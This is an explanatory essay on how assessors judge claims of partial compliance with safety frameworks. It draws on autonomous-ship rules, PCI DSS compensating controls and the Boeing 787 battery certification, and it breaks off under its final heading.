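# Judging partial compliance with AI safety frameworks written for different systems

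## What a claim of partial compliance says

A safety framework is a document, such as a law, technical standard, code of practice or company policy, that sets safety requirements for a class of systems. Its writers have particular systems in mind, and developers later build systems that the writers did not foresee. These developers often claim partial compliance, meaning that they meet some of the framework's requirements as written and replace, reinterpret or omit the rest. Aircraft manufacturers, medical device makers and AI companies have all made such claims. The assessor who decides whether a claim holds may be the developer itself, an auditor, a regulator or a court.

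The assessor has to compare what the developer did with the intent of each requirement, meaning the harm its writers wanted to prevent and how much protection they wanted against it. A measure can address the right harm but give too little protection, as a knee-high railing on a balcony does. Counting the requirements that the developer has met is not enough, because some omissions are harmless while others defeat the framework's purpose.

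A requirement is one thing that a framework obliges someone to do or to show. It comes with a reason, a scope (the systems and situations it covers) and some account of what will count as evidence. These parts are easy to see in the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026), which the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted in May for ships that run partly or wholly by software or remote control. Its scope is cargo ships under SOLAS, the main treaty on safety at sea, and excludes warships. The chapter on navigation has three layers. The first is a goal, safe navigation. The second is a set of functional requirements, for instance that the navigation system maintain adequate awareness of the situation around the ship. The third is a set of "expected performances" that a surveyor can check, such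 as continuous monitoring of the information that safe navigation needs. Surveys, tests and a risk assessment supply the evidence. Many older frameworks contain only the third layer, so the reader has to work out the reason.

A frontier safety framework is an AI company's published policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first pilot followed that September, according to its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. An earlier edition records that sixteen companies agreed at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to assess their models' risks and to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately reduced. METR later counted twelve published policies, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Much of the evidence under these policies comes from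 proxy evaluations, which test one thing in place of another that can't be measured directly. For example, an exam on laboratory technique may stand in for the ability to help someone make a weapon. The company that builds the model usually also writes the policy and judges its own compliance.

### How a requirement fails to carry over

A requirement can fail in three ways when applied to a new kind of system. The developer may be unable to carry it out, carrying it out may not serve its original purpose, or the requirement may leave out a hazard that only the new system has.

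Rule 5 of the international collision regulations of 1972, reprinted in Britannia P&I's *Rule 5 Look-out* (2024), requires every vessel to keep a proper lookout at all times. The lookout must use sight, hearing and all other available means suited to the conditions to make "a full appraisal of the situation and of the risk of collision". In the preamble to its new Code, the IMO acknowledges that it developed its existing rules on the basis that a ship would have at least a minimum crew on board, an assumption that uncrewed ships do not meet.

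Some of the duties around the lookout are impossible to carry out on an uncrewed ship. The international watchkeeping code, in the extract that the US National Maritime Center reproduces, lets an officer be the sole lookout in daylight, but only after weighing weather, visibility and traffic, and only if help can come to the bridge as soon as the officer calls for it. An uncrewed ship cannot meet that last condition because it has no crew to call. Whether it can comply with Rule 5 itself is disputed, and Norton Rose Fulbright's *The collision regulations and autonomous shipping* reports much discussion in the industry about whether strict compliance is possible. The answer depends largely on whether a camera has "sight".

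Suppose a court decides that it does. The owner fits cameras and microphones, runs them day and night, and sends the pictures to a control room where one operator has forty screens to watch. The ship now has continuous sight and hearing, but nobody is appraising the risk of collision. On a crewed ship, looking and listening nearly always led to that appraisal, because a sailor who sees another vessel bearing down also understands the danger and can shout to the helm. The drafters could therefore require sight and hearing and expect judgement to come with them. A court could still find a breach here, because Rule 5 states its purpose in the same sentence. If the rule required only sight and hearing, the court would have much less basis for finding one.

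Rule 5 also leaves out some hazards. The link to the shore can drop, an intruder can feed the operator false pictures, and two control rooms can send the ship conflicting orders. None of this could happen to a sailor keeping watch with binoculars, and an owner could fully comply with Rule 5 until the moment the link failed. The IMO therefore added requirements to detect cyber intrusion, to put the ship into a predefined safe state when the connection fails, and to prevent control from two places at once. These requirements may not be enough. In *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, an analysis of an advanced draft of the Code, Friedman (2026) objects that it deals mainly with risks to the ship's systems and hardly with risks that those systems create for others. For instance, an autonomous ship could lose its right of innocent passage by gathering information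 about a coast, even if nobody intended it to.

Before drafting the Code, the IMO reviewed its existing rules to see how they would apply to autonomous ships. According to JD Supra, a legal publisher, reviewers sorted the provisions into three groups: those that would prevent such ships from operating, those that needed no action, and those that would not prevent operation but might need amendment or contain gaps. Reviewers quickly notice duties that are impossible to perform. They are more likely to miss a duty that an owner can still perform but that achieves nothing, because compliance looks complete on paper. A hurried reviewer could well file such a duty under "no action".

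According to Haynes Boone's *New International Instrument to Address Autonomous Vessels*, the IMO's safety committee then preferred creating a new goal-based instrument to amending the old rules, reinterpreting them or relying on the equivalences they already allowed. A regulator dealing with a single unusual design can instead write a special condition, a requirement for that design alone. The new Code took effect on 1 July 2026 but is not yet binding. The IMO's announcement, *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), gives January 2032 as the date for a mandatory version. Until then, owners will have to argue their case under a mixture of old rules and voluntary ones.

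### Five claims and what each has to prove

The simplest claim is that the developer meets the requirement as written, which the developer proves with the evidence the framework asks for. If the system differs from the ones the drafters knew, an assessor who cares about intent will also want evidence that meeting the requirement as written still protects people.

A developer may instead claim that a requirement does not apply. It then has to show that the hazard is absent, and the absence of the thing the rule mentions is weaker evidence of this than it looks. An uncrewed ship has no tired sailor on the bridge, but the person monitoring it from shore also gets tired, so the IMO wants staffing decisions to account for fatigue among remote operators as well as crew. If the assessor agrees that a requirement should not apply, the developer usually receives an exemption, which is permission not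 to meet the requirement, generally with conditions.

Claims of equivalence are more demanding. The developer claims that a different measure protects at least as well as the original requirement would have. If it adopts the measure because it cannot meet the requirement as written, the measure is a compensating control. The Code permits one for the lookout by allowing a remote operator to keep watch from a control centre ashore. The developer has to identify the harm, establish how much protection the original measure gave, and show that the substitute gives as much in the same conditions, including fog and heavy traffic. It also has to address any new hazards the substitute creates, such as dependence on a radio link. The IMO modelled its approval process on its older guidelines for alternatives and equivalents, and the standard is the level of safety expected of a conventional ship. This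 standard is sensible but awkward to apply, because the assessor must know how well human lookouts perform.

A developer can also argue that a new system is sufficiently similar to a reference system, an earlier one that assessors have already accepted as safe (a "predicate" in US medical device law). For this argument to hold, the earlier acceptance must have rested on good evidence, and the two systems must be alike in the features that affect the hazard. Other similarities add little support. The IMO gives the example of a control centre that is approved to run one ship and then adds a second. Even if the room, staff and software stay the same, the authority may have to review the assumptions behind its approval, because each operator now has more to attend to.

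Last, a developer can argue that a framework's wording does not cover its case. Under the collision regulations, as the trade publication MarineLink points out, two ships are in sight of one another only when "one can be observed visually from the other". If only human eyes can observe visually, two uncrewed ships are never in sight of one another, so the rules on overtaking and crossing, which apply to ships in sight, do not apply to them. This argument rests only on the text, so it does not show whether the two ships will collide. The dispute over OpenAI's cyber safeguards and its Preparedness Framework is about a claim of this kind.

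Developers do not always specify which claim they are making. "Not applicable" on a form can mean that the hazard is absent, or that the measure was impossible and the developer did nothing in its place.

### Letter and intent

Legal philosophers have argued for decades over how far the words of a rule should control its application, mostly using one example. Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly excludes a car, but Hart asked whether it also excludes bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes. He argued that general words have a core of settled meaning and around it a "penumbra" of debatable cases, which share some features with the standard case and lack others. Human invention keeps producing such cases, including the ship's camera, which is in the penumbra of "sight".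 The facts of a debatable case don't settle whether the word covers it, so someone has to take responsibility for deciding.

Lon Fuller, an American legal philosopher, replied that even the core depends on purpose. Suppose some patriots want to put a military truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but it is far from obvious that the rule ought to keep it out. Fuller's second example was a rule against sleeping in a railway station. A passenger who nods off at three in the morning while waiting for a late train breaks the rule, but a man who settles down for the night with a blanket and pillow does not if the police arrest him before he falls asleep. If the purpose of the rule is to stop people from using the station as lodgings, applying it literally gives the wrong result in both cases. A judgment of partial compliance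 can go wrong in both directions too, because a developer may depart from a framework's wording without endangering anyone, or follow it faithfully and leave the danger in place.

Schauer's *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (2008) argues that Fuller was right that following a rule's words can sometimes give a bad answer, but wrong to deny that words carry meaning from one case to the next. Fuller's truck is a good example only because it really is a vehicle; nobody would be puzzled by a memorial flower bed. Schauer also records that Hart later conceded part of Fuller's point, accepting that a legal system may use a rule's purpose to identify its clear cases, though nothing in the nature of law requires it to. Reading by purpose is therefore a choice, and a framework can include a rule that makes this choice in advance, as the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI does.

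The main argument for reading by purpose is that no drafter can foresee everything. Schauer draws on the philosopher Friedrich Waismann, who held that even the most precise term can become vague when something unexpected happens. J. L. Austin's example was a goldfinch that passes every test for being a goldfinch and then explodes. With a new technology, unexpected cases are normal, so an assessor who reads only the words will pass systems whose dangers the drafters never imagined and fail others for harmless differences.

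The opposing argument is that a rule is supposed to restrain the people who apply it. Schauer holds that refusing to let judges, bureaucrats or police officers rewrite a rule to fit what they think best, perhaps mistakenly, sometimes means accepting a bad result. Literal reading also lets a developer find out what it must do before it builds anything, and makes two assessors more likely to reach the same answer. The risk of rewriting is more serious when a developer interprets a rule that binds it, because the developer may profit from misreading the rule's purpose, while Schauer's officials usually do not. A developer that appeals to purpose to excuse a departure from the wording therefore owes more proof than one that followed the text. The developer's need to know its obligations in advance is also a reason against letting a regulator invoke an unstated purpose to punish it for doing exactly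 what the words required.

Anyone who appeals to intent needs evidence of it other than their own preferences. The best evidence is a stated objective, such as the closing words of Rule 5 or the goal at the head of each technical chapter in the IMO's Code. Preambles and official guidance also often give the rationale. But stated aims can conflict. Friedman notes that the Code defines autonomous operation by the absence of human intervention and then requires human oversight throughout, so a developer and a regulator could each quote it in good faith.

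Drafting history (earlier drafts, committee reports and rejected options) can show which harm the drafters were worried about. It is less helpful for a machine they never thought of. Schauer distinguishes the purpose a reasonable reader would see in a rule from what its drafters had in mind, and the drafters of 1972 probably did not consider control rooms ashore.

The accident that led to a rule can help explain its purpose. The first SOLAS convention, adopted in 1914 after the Titanic sank, included provisions for a continuous radio watch. The only radio operator on a nearby ship had gone to bed before the Titanic's distress calls began, so an alarm that reliably wakes the operator might do as well as a second operator.

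These sources identify the harm more clearly than the degree of protection required. Rule 5 requires a "proper" lookout but doesn't specify how many approaching ships a proper lookout may miss.

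## Substitute controls in payment card security

The payment card industry specifies in more detail than the shipping rules do when a firm may replace a required measure with a different one. Its security standard, PCI DSS, applies to businesses that store, process or transmit card data. The leading card brands established it to help businesses reduce fraud, according to Verizon's *2018 Payment Security Report* (2018). The PCI Security Standards Council published the current version, 4.0.1, as the *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024). The card brands and the banks that handle merchants' card payments decide which firms must prove that they comply.

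Most requirements come with a statement of their purpose. Under Requirement 8.4.2, for example, firms must use multi-factor login for all access over a network to the cardholder data environment, roughly the systems that hold or handle card data. Users have to prove who they are in at least two different ways, such as with a password and a smart card. The assessor checks this by examining the configuration and watching people log in. According to a note on the requirement's purpose, an attacker posing as a legitimate user would have to compromise more than one kind of proof. The requirement also has a one-sentence objective, that nobody can get in "by the use of a single authentication factor".

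A firm that does not meet a requirement as written can still pass. It can use a compensating control if something prevents it from complying, or what the standard calls the customized approach if it could comply but would rather do something else. In June 2026 the PCI Security Standards Council published guidance on both options because people often misunderstood them. The guidance adds no new requirements, according to *PCI DSS* (2026), a summary by the consultancy Forvis Mazars.

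### Criteria for a compensating control

Under Appendix B of the standard, a firm may use a compensating control only if a legitimate technical or business constraint prevents it from meeting the requirement, and it must document that constraint. This stops firms from using substitutes merely because they are cheaper or easier. In an interview on the PCI Security Standards Council's blog, Lauren Holloway, the council's director of data security standards, gives the common example of an old system that nobody can update. In a presentation, Sutcliffe, White and Holloway, all council staff, rule out poor planning and business convenience to please customers as reasons. But firms partly create their own constraints. A company that puts off replacing a server for ten years will end up with one it cannot update, and the assessor has to decide when that counts as poor planning.

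The substitute must meet the "intent and rigor" of the original requirement. A measure fails on intent if it addresses a different harm. Sutcliffe and colleagues imagine an employer that makes its staff cycle to work to limit air pollution. A company shuttle bus in bad weather is an acceptable compensating control, but an employee's own quad bike is not, even though both get people to work. A measure presumably fails on rigor if it has the right aim but the firm applies it half-heartedly, such as a bus that runs on only some wet days.

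A substitute must also provide a similar level of defense, so that a firm cannot swap a strong measure for a weak one with the same aim. The firm identifies what the original defended against from its stated objective or, if it has none, from the note on its purpose. Neither usually contains a number, so the assessor has to judge what counts as "similar". The assessor does this separately for each firm, since a control that works in one environment may fail in another.

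The substitute must also go "above and beyond" the other requirements in the standard, so that a firm cannot count the same measure twice. For example, the standard requires firms to encrypt administrators' passwords sent over the network so that nobody can intercept and read them. A firm that cannot do this may not substitute complex passwords and account lockouts after repeated wrong guesses, because neither stops interception and the standard already requires both for passwords. The firm may count a measure that the standard requires only in another area, and it may combine existing measures with new ones. If a supplier has not yet issued a fix for a vulnerable network interface, for instance, the firm could isolate that part of the network, let only the necessary devices connect, and monitor all traffic to the interface for intrusions.

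The firm must address the additional risk of not meeting the requirement. Otherwise it could reproduce the main benefit of the original measure and ignore others, such as the way a smart card makes it harder for two employees to share an account. The criterion's wording covers risks from the missing measure but does not clearly cover risks the substitute introduces. A firm that moves all its passwords into one electronic vault, for example, gives attackers a new target, and a careful assessor would look into that too.

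Finally, a compensating control has to work now and in the future, and it cannot excuse a past failure. A firm that skipped a task two quarters ago and did nothing about it then cannot later present some other good practice as the substitute. Holloway explains that the council never meant to allow this and made the point explicit in version 4.0. A substitute protects people only while it is running, so a later explanation does nothing for the months without protection. However, a firm with a working process for noticing missed tasks and catching up on them does not automatically fail because one task was late.

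### An old server that cannot check a second factor

Suppose a cinema chain processes card payments on a server whose login program accepts only a username and password. The maker has gone out of business, and a replacement will take fourteen months. The chain wants to claim a compensating control for Requirement 8.4.2.

The assessor should first check whether the firm needs a substitute control. The standard allows a firm to apply multi-factor login at the entrance to the network instead of on each machine. If every connection to the server passes through a gateway that checks a password and a smart card, the firm meets the requirement as written, even though the server checks only a password. The requirement also does not apply to someone sitting at the server's own keyboard. A firm that could use either arrangement has no constraint to document as grounds for a substitute control.

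Suppose that neither will work. The server is in a data centre four hours away, and technicians need it several times a day. Their maintenance program runs only on two workstations that are as old as the server and, like it, cannot read a smart card. The gateway cannot carry the program's traffic. The chain then fills in the six-field worksheet in Appendix C of the standard.

| Field | What the firm must explain | The cinema chain's entry |
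|---|---|---|
| Constraints | Why it cannot meet the requirement | The server, workstations and gateway cannot support a second factor; the new server arrives in fourteen months |
| Definition of compensating controls | What the substitutes are, and how they serve the original objective and handle any increased risk | The server accepts connections only over a dedicated line from the two workstations, in a locked room where a guard checks badges; a supervisor issues each technician a password that works for one session |
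| Objective | The aim of the original control, and the aim that the substitute meets | Original: one factor is not enough to get in. Substitute: a stolen password is useless without entry to the room |
| Identified risk | Any additional risk from lacking the original control | A technician already in the room could use a colleague's password |
| Validation | How it tested the substitutes | Testers with a valid password tried to connect from every other part of the network, tried to enter the room without a badge, and tried to reuse an old password |
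| Maintenance | How it will keep them working | Monthly repeat of the tests, and another after any network change, until the new server arrives |

An assessor could reasonably accept this after repeating enough of the tests to trust the results. An outsider who tricks a technician into revealing a password still has to get past the guard, so the attacker must defeat two separate protections, as with a smart card. The locked room counts as "above and beyond" because the standard requires entry controls around card data systems but does not make them part of a login. One-session passwords prevent a colleague in the room from reusing a password they saw in an earlier session.

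The objective field has two halves because the substitute control's aim need not match the standard's. This helps the chain because the standard's objective refers to authentication factors, and a guard on a door is not strictly a factor in the server's login. The chain can state its own aim, and the assessor then judges whether it is close enough to the original.

Suppose the chain proposes something cheaper. Technicians will choose longer passwords, change them every 90 days and enter a second password. The server will lock an account after repeated wrong guesses, and the chain will log every access. This proposal fails as a substitute, though each measure except perhaps the second password is good practice. The standard already requires strong passwords, lockouts and logs. Where a password is the only proof of identity, it also requires either the 90-day change or continuous analysis of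 the account's security. Two passwords do not count as two factors under the standard. Most importantly, a criminal who has tricked a technician into revealing both passwords can log in from anywhere on the network that can reach the server. None of these measures would stop the break-in, though the log might show it later.

### Choosing a different control

The customized approach is for firms that could meet a requirement as written but choose not to. Goodspeed (2022) explains in *PCI DSS v4.0* that the PCI Security Standards Council introduced it because firms wanted to use new technologies that did not fit the traditional rules. A firm's reason for departing from the text therefore determines whether it uses a compensating control or the customized approach. The council's guide to risk analysis, *PCI DSS v4.x* (2023), gives the example of a firm that wants to perform a task less often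 than the standard requires. The firm can document a compensating control if a constraint prevents it from keeping to the schedule, but if it only prefers a different schedule, it has to design a customized control and prove that the control meets the requirement's objective.

The objective identifies the harm a firm must prevent but often gives little idea of how well the firm must prevent it. For example, where passwords are the only proof of identity, one objective is that nobody can use an undetected stolen password "indefinitely". A system that made passwords expire after five years would meet this objective as worded. The standard closes this loophole because it expects a customized control to provide at least as much security as the requirement it replaces. Here, that requirement limits passwords to 90 days or calls for continuous analysis of the account. The written requirement therefore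 still sets the minimum level of protection, even for a firm that no longer follows it. This test is slightly stricter than the one for a compensating control, which must provide a "similar" level of defense. The stricter test seems fair for a firm that could have complied with the written requirement.

The firm documents each customized control in a controls matrix, which describes the control and how it meets the objective, and records what the firm tested, when, how and with what results. The firm must also monitor whether the control continues to work, and must keep the evidence.

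A targeted risk analysis then examines what could go wrong for that one requirement. *PCI DSS 4.0 Targeted Risk Analysis*, a guide from the security company VikingCloud, explains that the council's template uses "mischief" to mean the opposite of the objective, such as malicious software running when the objective is to prevent it. The firm describes the mischief and its effects, and explains how its control would prevent them. VikingCloud also advises the firm to consider how an attacker might get round the control and how the firm would detect a failure. Throughout, the firm has to assume a capable and highly motivated attacker. Senior management must approve the evidence, and the firm has to repeat the analysis at least once a year.

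The standard has no tests for a control that a firm has invented, so the assessor must devise, run and document them. This takes more skill than following a list, and two assessors may well devise different tests for the same control. Firms that assess themselves by questionnaire cannot use this route unless they bring in a qualified assessor.

An assessor who helped design or build a customized control must not devise its tests, assess it or assist with the assessment. Someone who designed a control will tend to test for the failures they already thought of, and has a reason to want it to pass. The June guidance applies the same separation to compensating controls. Holloway says, in an interview that Goodspeed posted, that a firm that needs an outside assessor to design its control may be a poor candidate for the customized approach, because it may struggle to maintain the control. The separation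 does not remove every conflict of interest, because the firm under assessment usually hires the assessor.

Some requirements have no customized objective, and firms cannot use the customized approach for them. The law firm McDermott Will & Emery's summary, *PCI DSS 4.0 Introduces Transformational Change*, gives the example of the ban on storing authentication data, such as PINs and card verification codes, after the bank has authorized a payment. The ban applies even to encrypted data. Protecting stored codes in another way would not achieve the ban's purpose, which is to leave no codes for a thief to steal.

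A firm also may not use a compensating control to repair a customized one. Holloway explains that the firm designed the customized control itself to meet the objective, so adding a substitute when the design falls short would make no sense. The firm should change the design instead. A constraint would be a weak excuse, since nobody forced the firm to choose an inadequate control. Stacking substitutes is also risky, because if each assessor accepts something "similar" to the previous measure, a few small losses can add up to a large one.

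The ban applies to a single control, so a firm may meet the same requirement with a compensating control on some machines and the customized approach on others. In Holloway's example, one type of server cannot meet a malware requirement and needs a compensating control, while the firm has its own new method of detecting malware on other machines. The firm has to document each use separately. According to the June guidance, an assessor may be unable to validate even a working control if the documents are incomplete, and the documents should make sense without knowledge that employees haven't written down.

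### Whether validated firms are safer

Firms with valid certificates have suffered serious breaches. The retailer Target passed its assessment in September 2013, and thieves began taking card numbers from its tills that November. Defenders of the standard usually reply that such firms had stopped complying by the time of the attack.

Drift is common. Verizon, which both assesses firms and investigates breaches, reported in 2015 that 80% of organizations failed their interim assessment, the check between two annual ones. The figure in its 2013 report was 92.5%, according to the trade publication Digital Transactions. Verizon concluded that passing an assessment proves only that a company could demonstrate compliance at that moment, for the sites and systems the assessor sampled. Security Magazine's *Is Payment Card Security Slipping?* (2018) reports that the share of organizations maintaining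 full compliance had fallen to 52.4% by 2017, after years of improvement. The PCI Security Standards Council acknowledged in *Best Practices for Maintaining PCI DSS Compliance* (2019) that most organizations had yet to master staying compliant.

The best evidence that compliance helps comes from comparing these figures with compliance among firms that suffered breaches. According to eWeek's account of Verizon's 2018 report, only 8.4% of organizations with a confirmed card data breach had Requirement 10, on logging and monitoring access, in place at the time. In Verizon's compliance figures, 52.4% of organizations were fully compliant, so at least that share must have met Requirement 10. This wide gap is consistent with the claim that monitoring prevents breaches, or at least catches intruders early.

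The comparison does not prove the claim, because the groups probably differ in other ways. Violino (2015) notes that the assessment data in the 2015 report came from Verizon's own assessors at large multinational firms, and the breached organizations may have been smaller or generally more careless. Investigators also search a breached firm knowing that something went wrong. If they check hundreds of requirements, they will nearly always find one the firm had not met, and they would probably find one at many firms that nobody has attacked. If any lapse counts as drift out of compliance, no breach could count against the standard. A fairer test would apply the same search to similar firms with and without breaches.

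None of these figures separates firms that relied on substitutes from firms that met every requirement as written, so they cannot show whether the criteria for substitutes work. There is some reason to expect substitutes to degrade faster than the controls they replace. A smart card reader blocks every login without a card, whereas the cinema chain depends on a supervisor to issue a new password for every session, even on a busy evening. The annual review of compensating controls and the worksheet's maintenance field address this problem, but a routine can lapse long before the next review.

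### What the scheme presupposes

These tests work as well as they do because the threat is well understood. Attackers have been stealing card data for decades, and the objective of most requirements is to stop them in one particular way. A firm can therefore write down the harm a requirement is meant to prevent and check whether its substitute prevents it. The assessor also has an established measure for comparison. For example, someone deciding whether a guarded room protects as well as a smart card at least understands how a smart card protects.

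An assessor without that knowledge could follow the same procedure and learn much less. If nobody knows how much protection the original measure gave, the assessor can hardly judge whether a substitute gives similar protection. An assessor who doesn't know how attackers might behave also can't devise good tests. These problems are worse for new kinds of asset, including AI models whose developers may propose substitute security measures.

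The scheme also deals with one requirement at a time. A firm fills in a worksheet when it cannot meet a requirement, so it never fills one in for a danger that no requirement covers, such as the lost shore link that Rule 5 leaves out.

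## The Boeing 787 battery and tests in place of established rules

A payment card assessor can only apply existing requirements, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves aircraft designs in the United States, can also write new ones when a design creates a new danger. In 2007 it wrote nine requirements for the lithium-ion batteries on the Boeing 787. Boeing and its suppliers tested the batteries, the FAA accepted the evidence, and the first airline received its 787 in September 2011. In January 2013 two of the batteries failed within nine days of each other.

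### Equivalent safety, special conditions and exemptions

A manufacturer normally earns a type certificate, the FAA's approval of a design, by showing that the design meets every requirement that applies to it. Section 21.21 of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles* also lets the FAA approve a design that does not comply with an airworthiness requirement if other factors compensate and "provide an equivalent level of safety".

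This equivalent-safety finding resembles a compensating control. Suppose a rule sets a minimum width for an emergency exit, and a manufacturer proposes a slightly narrower exit with a door that opens faster. The rule still fits the design well enough to provide a basis for comparison, which is how quickly passengers can get out. Under the FAA's internal order *Standardized Procedures for Usage of Issue Papers* (2014), staff make the finding when an applicant cannot show literal compliance. They explain their technical reasons in a public memorandum, which also records the features the aircraft must keep for the finding to remain valid.

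Section 21.16 provides for special conditions when the existing rules lack adequate or appropriate safety standards for a "novel or unusual design feature." The FAA drafts the missing standard for that one design and publishes it for comment. Under the order, staff may not use special conditions to raise the standard for ordinary features. Staff must issue special conditions even if the manufacturer has already promised to comply, so that there is an exact record of what the aircraft had to meet.

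By law, a special condition must establish a level of safety equivalent to that of the existing regulations. Judging this equivalence is harder than comparing two exits, because the existing regulations may not cover the hazard. The FAA has to work out how safe the older designs were supposed to be and then decide what would make the new one as safe.

The FAA's *Petition for Exemption or Rulemaking* requires petitioners for an exemption to name the rule, explain how the exemption would benefit the public as a whole, and show either that it would not harm safety or that it would provide at least as much safety as the rule. The safety requirement overlaps with an equivalent-safety finding, but to meet the public-interest test, petitioners must also give a reason beyond their own convenience. An exemption suits cases where the rule plainly applies and the petitioner wants relief from it.

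Section 21.21 also requires the FAA to find that no feature makes an aircraft unsafe for its category, even if the aircraft meets every other requirement. This covers dangers that those requirements miss, but only if somebody notices them.

### Old rules and a new kind of battery

The FAA's battery rules came from an earlier code that the agency carried over into its present regulations in 1965. It added rules for nickel-cadmium batteries in 1977 and 1978, after they became common in small aircraft and fires increased. Boeing told the FAA in September 2004 that it wanted to use lithium-ion batteries instead, according to *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), the National Transportation Safety Board's report on the first of the two failures.

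The old rules did not address several ways lithium-ion batteries fail. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2007) explains that they are much more prone than older types to thermal runaway, in which a cell heats itself faster and faster. Overcharging can deposit unstable metallic lithium inside the cell, which may then ignite. Discharging some types too far permanently damages the electrodes, and the simple voltage reading available to pilots may not reveal the damage. Some types also contain a flammable liquid electrolyte. The FAA already had a rule on flammable fluids but had never applied it to airliner batteries, because the liquids in the older types do not burn.

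The nine conditions covered these hazards and several others. Boeing had to keep cells at a safe temperature and pressure during any foreseeable charging or discharging, control the charging rate automatically, and disconnect the charger if the battery overheated or failed. It also had to prevent dangerous gases from building up, meet the flammable fluid rule, and protect nearby equipment from corrosive leaks and from the greatest heat a short circuit could produce. Two conditions dealt with low-charge warnings and maintenance. The most ambitious, Condition 2, required a design that would "preclude the occurrence of self-sustaining, uncontrolled increases in temperature or pressure".

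The pilots' union asked the FAA to add a requirement for a means of putting out a battery fire in flight, and later clarified that its main concern was preventing one. It also wanted the conditions to keep explosive and toxic gases out of the cabin. The FAA replied that the conditions were intended to prevent battery fires and already limited gases to less than hazardous quantities everywhere on the aircraft, and it issued them unchanged.

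Special conditions apply to one design at a time, so the work of writing them can go on for decades. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2026) contains a separate set for non-rechargeable lithium batteries that Honeywell is installing on the Boeing 757.

### Boeing's evidence

The nine conditions specified results but not the tests that would prove them, so Boeing had to propose methods and the FAA had to approve them. Boeing had hired the French company Thales to design the power conversion system, and Thales hired the Japanese manufacturer GS Yuasa to make the batteries. Each battery had eight cells in a metal case. The 787 carried one as its main battery and another to start the auxiliary power unit, a small engine in the tail that supplies electricity.

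Boeing's safety assessment distinguished two hazards. A battery that vented smoke and caught fire could be catastrophic, so Boeing set a limit of one such event in a billion flight hours. Venting without fire was less serious and had a limit of one in 10 million. Boeing concluded that only overcharging could cause a fire and designed extra protection against overcharging. It expected a cell with an internal short circuit to vent smoke and assumed that the other seven cells would survive. The aircraft's ventilation was expected to handle the smoke.

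This assumption rested mainly on one test. In November 2006 GS Yuasa drove a steel nail through a cell in a fully charged battery to cause a short circuit. The cell vented smoke, and the neighbouring cells got warmer but did not vent. The companies later told the NTSB that they had run other nail tests on whole batteries, but there were no records for the investigators to review.

To estimate how often venting would occur, GS Yuasa used the record of about 14,000 industrial cells it had built to a similar design, none of which had failed. From this record Boeing derived a rate of about one venting event in 10 million flight hours, exactly at its limit.

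GS Yuasa also subjected batteries to external short circuits, overcharging, complete discharge and storage at 85°C. None of these tests sent a cell into thermal runaway. The results were reassuring about these abuses, but they did not show how a cell in thermal runaway would affect the cells next to it.

There had been warnings during development. In the same month as the nail test, a battery caught fire at the company developing the charger, possibly after an internal short circuit. In July 2009 another battery vented during a test of the electrical system. After each event, GS Yuasa and Thales redesigned the battery, mainly to prevent faulty charging. The FAA knew about both.

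### What investigators found after the fire

On 7 January 2013, cleaners found smoke in the cabin of a Japan Airlines 787 parked at a gate in Boston, after the passengers and crew had left. A mechanic opened the equipment bay and found two flames about three inches high on the auxiliary power unit's battery. A firefighter later suffered a minor burn. One cell had short-circuited internally, and thermal runaway had spread through the battery. On 16 January, the main battery failed on an All Nippon Airways 787, which made an emergency landing in Takamatsu, Japan. The damage had again spread from one cell to the whole battery. The FAA grounded the US 787 fleet the same day.

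Boeing's assumption about smoke also failed in Boston. The ventilation system needed electricity to move the valves that would direct smoke overboard. With the engines off, all the power came from the auxiliary power unit, which shut down when its battery failed. The battery failure therefore disabled the ventilation Boeing was relying on to make such a failure harmless.

The NTSB hired the testing company Underwriters Laboratories (UL) to repeat the nail test under other conditions, and the Japan Transport Safety Board (JTSB) ran its own trials. The battery case is electrically grounded on the aircraft, but it was not in the 2006 test.

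| Tester | Case grounded? | Approximate temperature | Did runaway spread? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GS Yuasa, 2006 | No | 10–15°C | No |
| UL | Yes, by one wire | 11–14°C | No |
| UL | No | 70°C | Yes, to every cell |
| JTSB | No | 30°C | No |
| JTSB | Yes | 30°C | Yes |
| JTSB | Yes | 70°C | Yes |

Six tests are too few to separate the effects of heat and grounding precisely, but both seem to matter, and GS Yuasa had tested a cool, ungrounded battery. Even UL's grounded test was milder than conditions on the aircraft. A large current burned out the test's only ground wire within 30 seconds of the cell venting, whereas the aircraft has other paths to ground, and the wire on the Boston battery survived. GS Yuasa had also tested a preproduction battery, whose vents were arranged differently from those in the certified design.

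The 70°C in the table was the battery's maximum operating temperature. Boeing had used the same limit that suited the nickel-cadmium batteries on other aircraft, although the 787's battery had a different chemistry. UL found that the 787's cells began to heat themselves at 62°C, so a battery within its official limit could already be heating toward thermal runaway.

The battery's temperature sensors were also in the wrong place for Condition 1, which required safe temperatures in the cells. They were on two of the metal bars that connect the cells. When UL simulated repeated starts of the auxiliary power unit, a joint on one cell reached 157°C, hot enough to melt the material that keeps the cell's electrodes apart. The bars stayed cooler and warmed up later, and the monitoring system did not detect the problem.

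Boeing's safety assessment assumed that thermal runaway would not spread, but it neither stated nor justified that assumption. The draft FAA guidance that Boeing said it was following advised manufacturers to identify and justify their assumptions and, where they could not fully justify a critical one, to build extra caution into the analysis or design. Boeing employees acting on the FAA's behalf and the FAA's own engineers reviewed the assessment, but neither group caught the omission. The NTSB attributes this partly to the lack of a document connecting each special condition to the relevant hazard, assumption, design requirement and test. Someone tracing Condition 2 through such a document would probably have noticed that nobody had planned a runaway test for certification.

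Boeing's representative testified at the investigators' hearing that the company had used state-of-the-art testing, and that thermal runaway had not spread in the nail test, the abuse tests or the 2009 venting. But the abuse tests never produced a runaway, and the 2009 test had another purpose. A joint FAA and Boeing team, reviewing work that the two organizations had done or approved, concluded in March 2014 that the 787 was soundly designed and met its intended safety level. The NTSB recommended that the FAA convene independent experts early in the certification of new technology.

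### Two events in 52,000 hours

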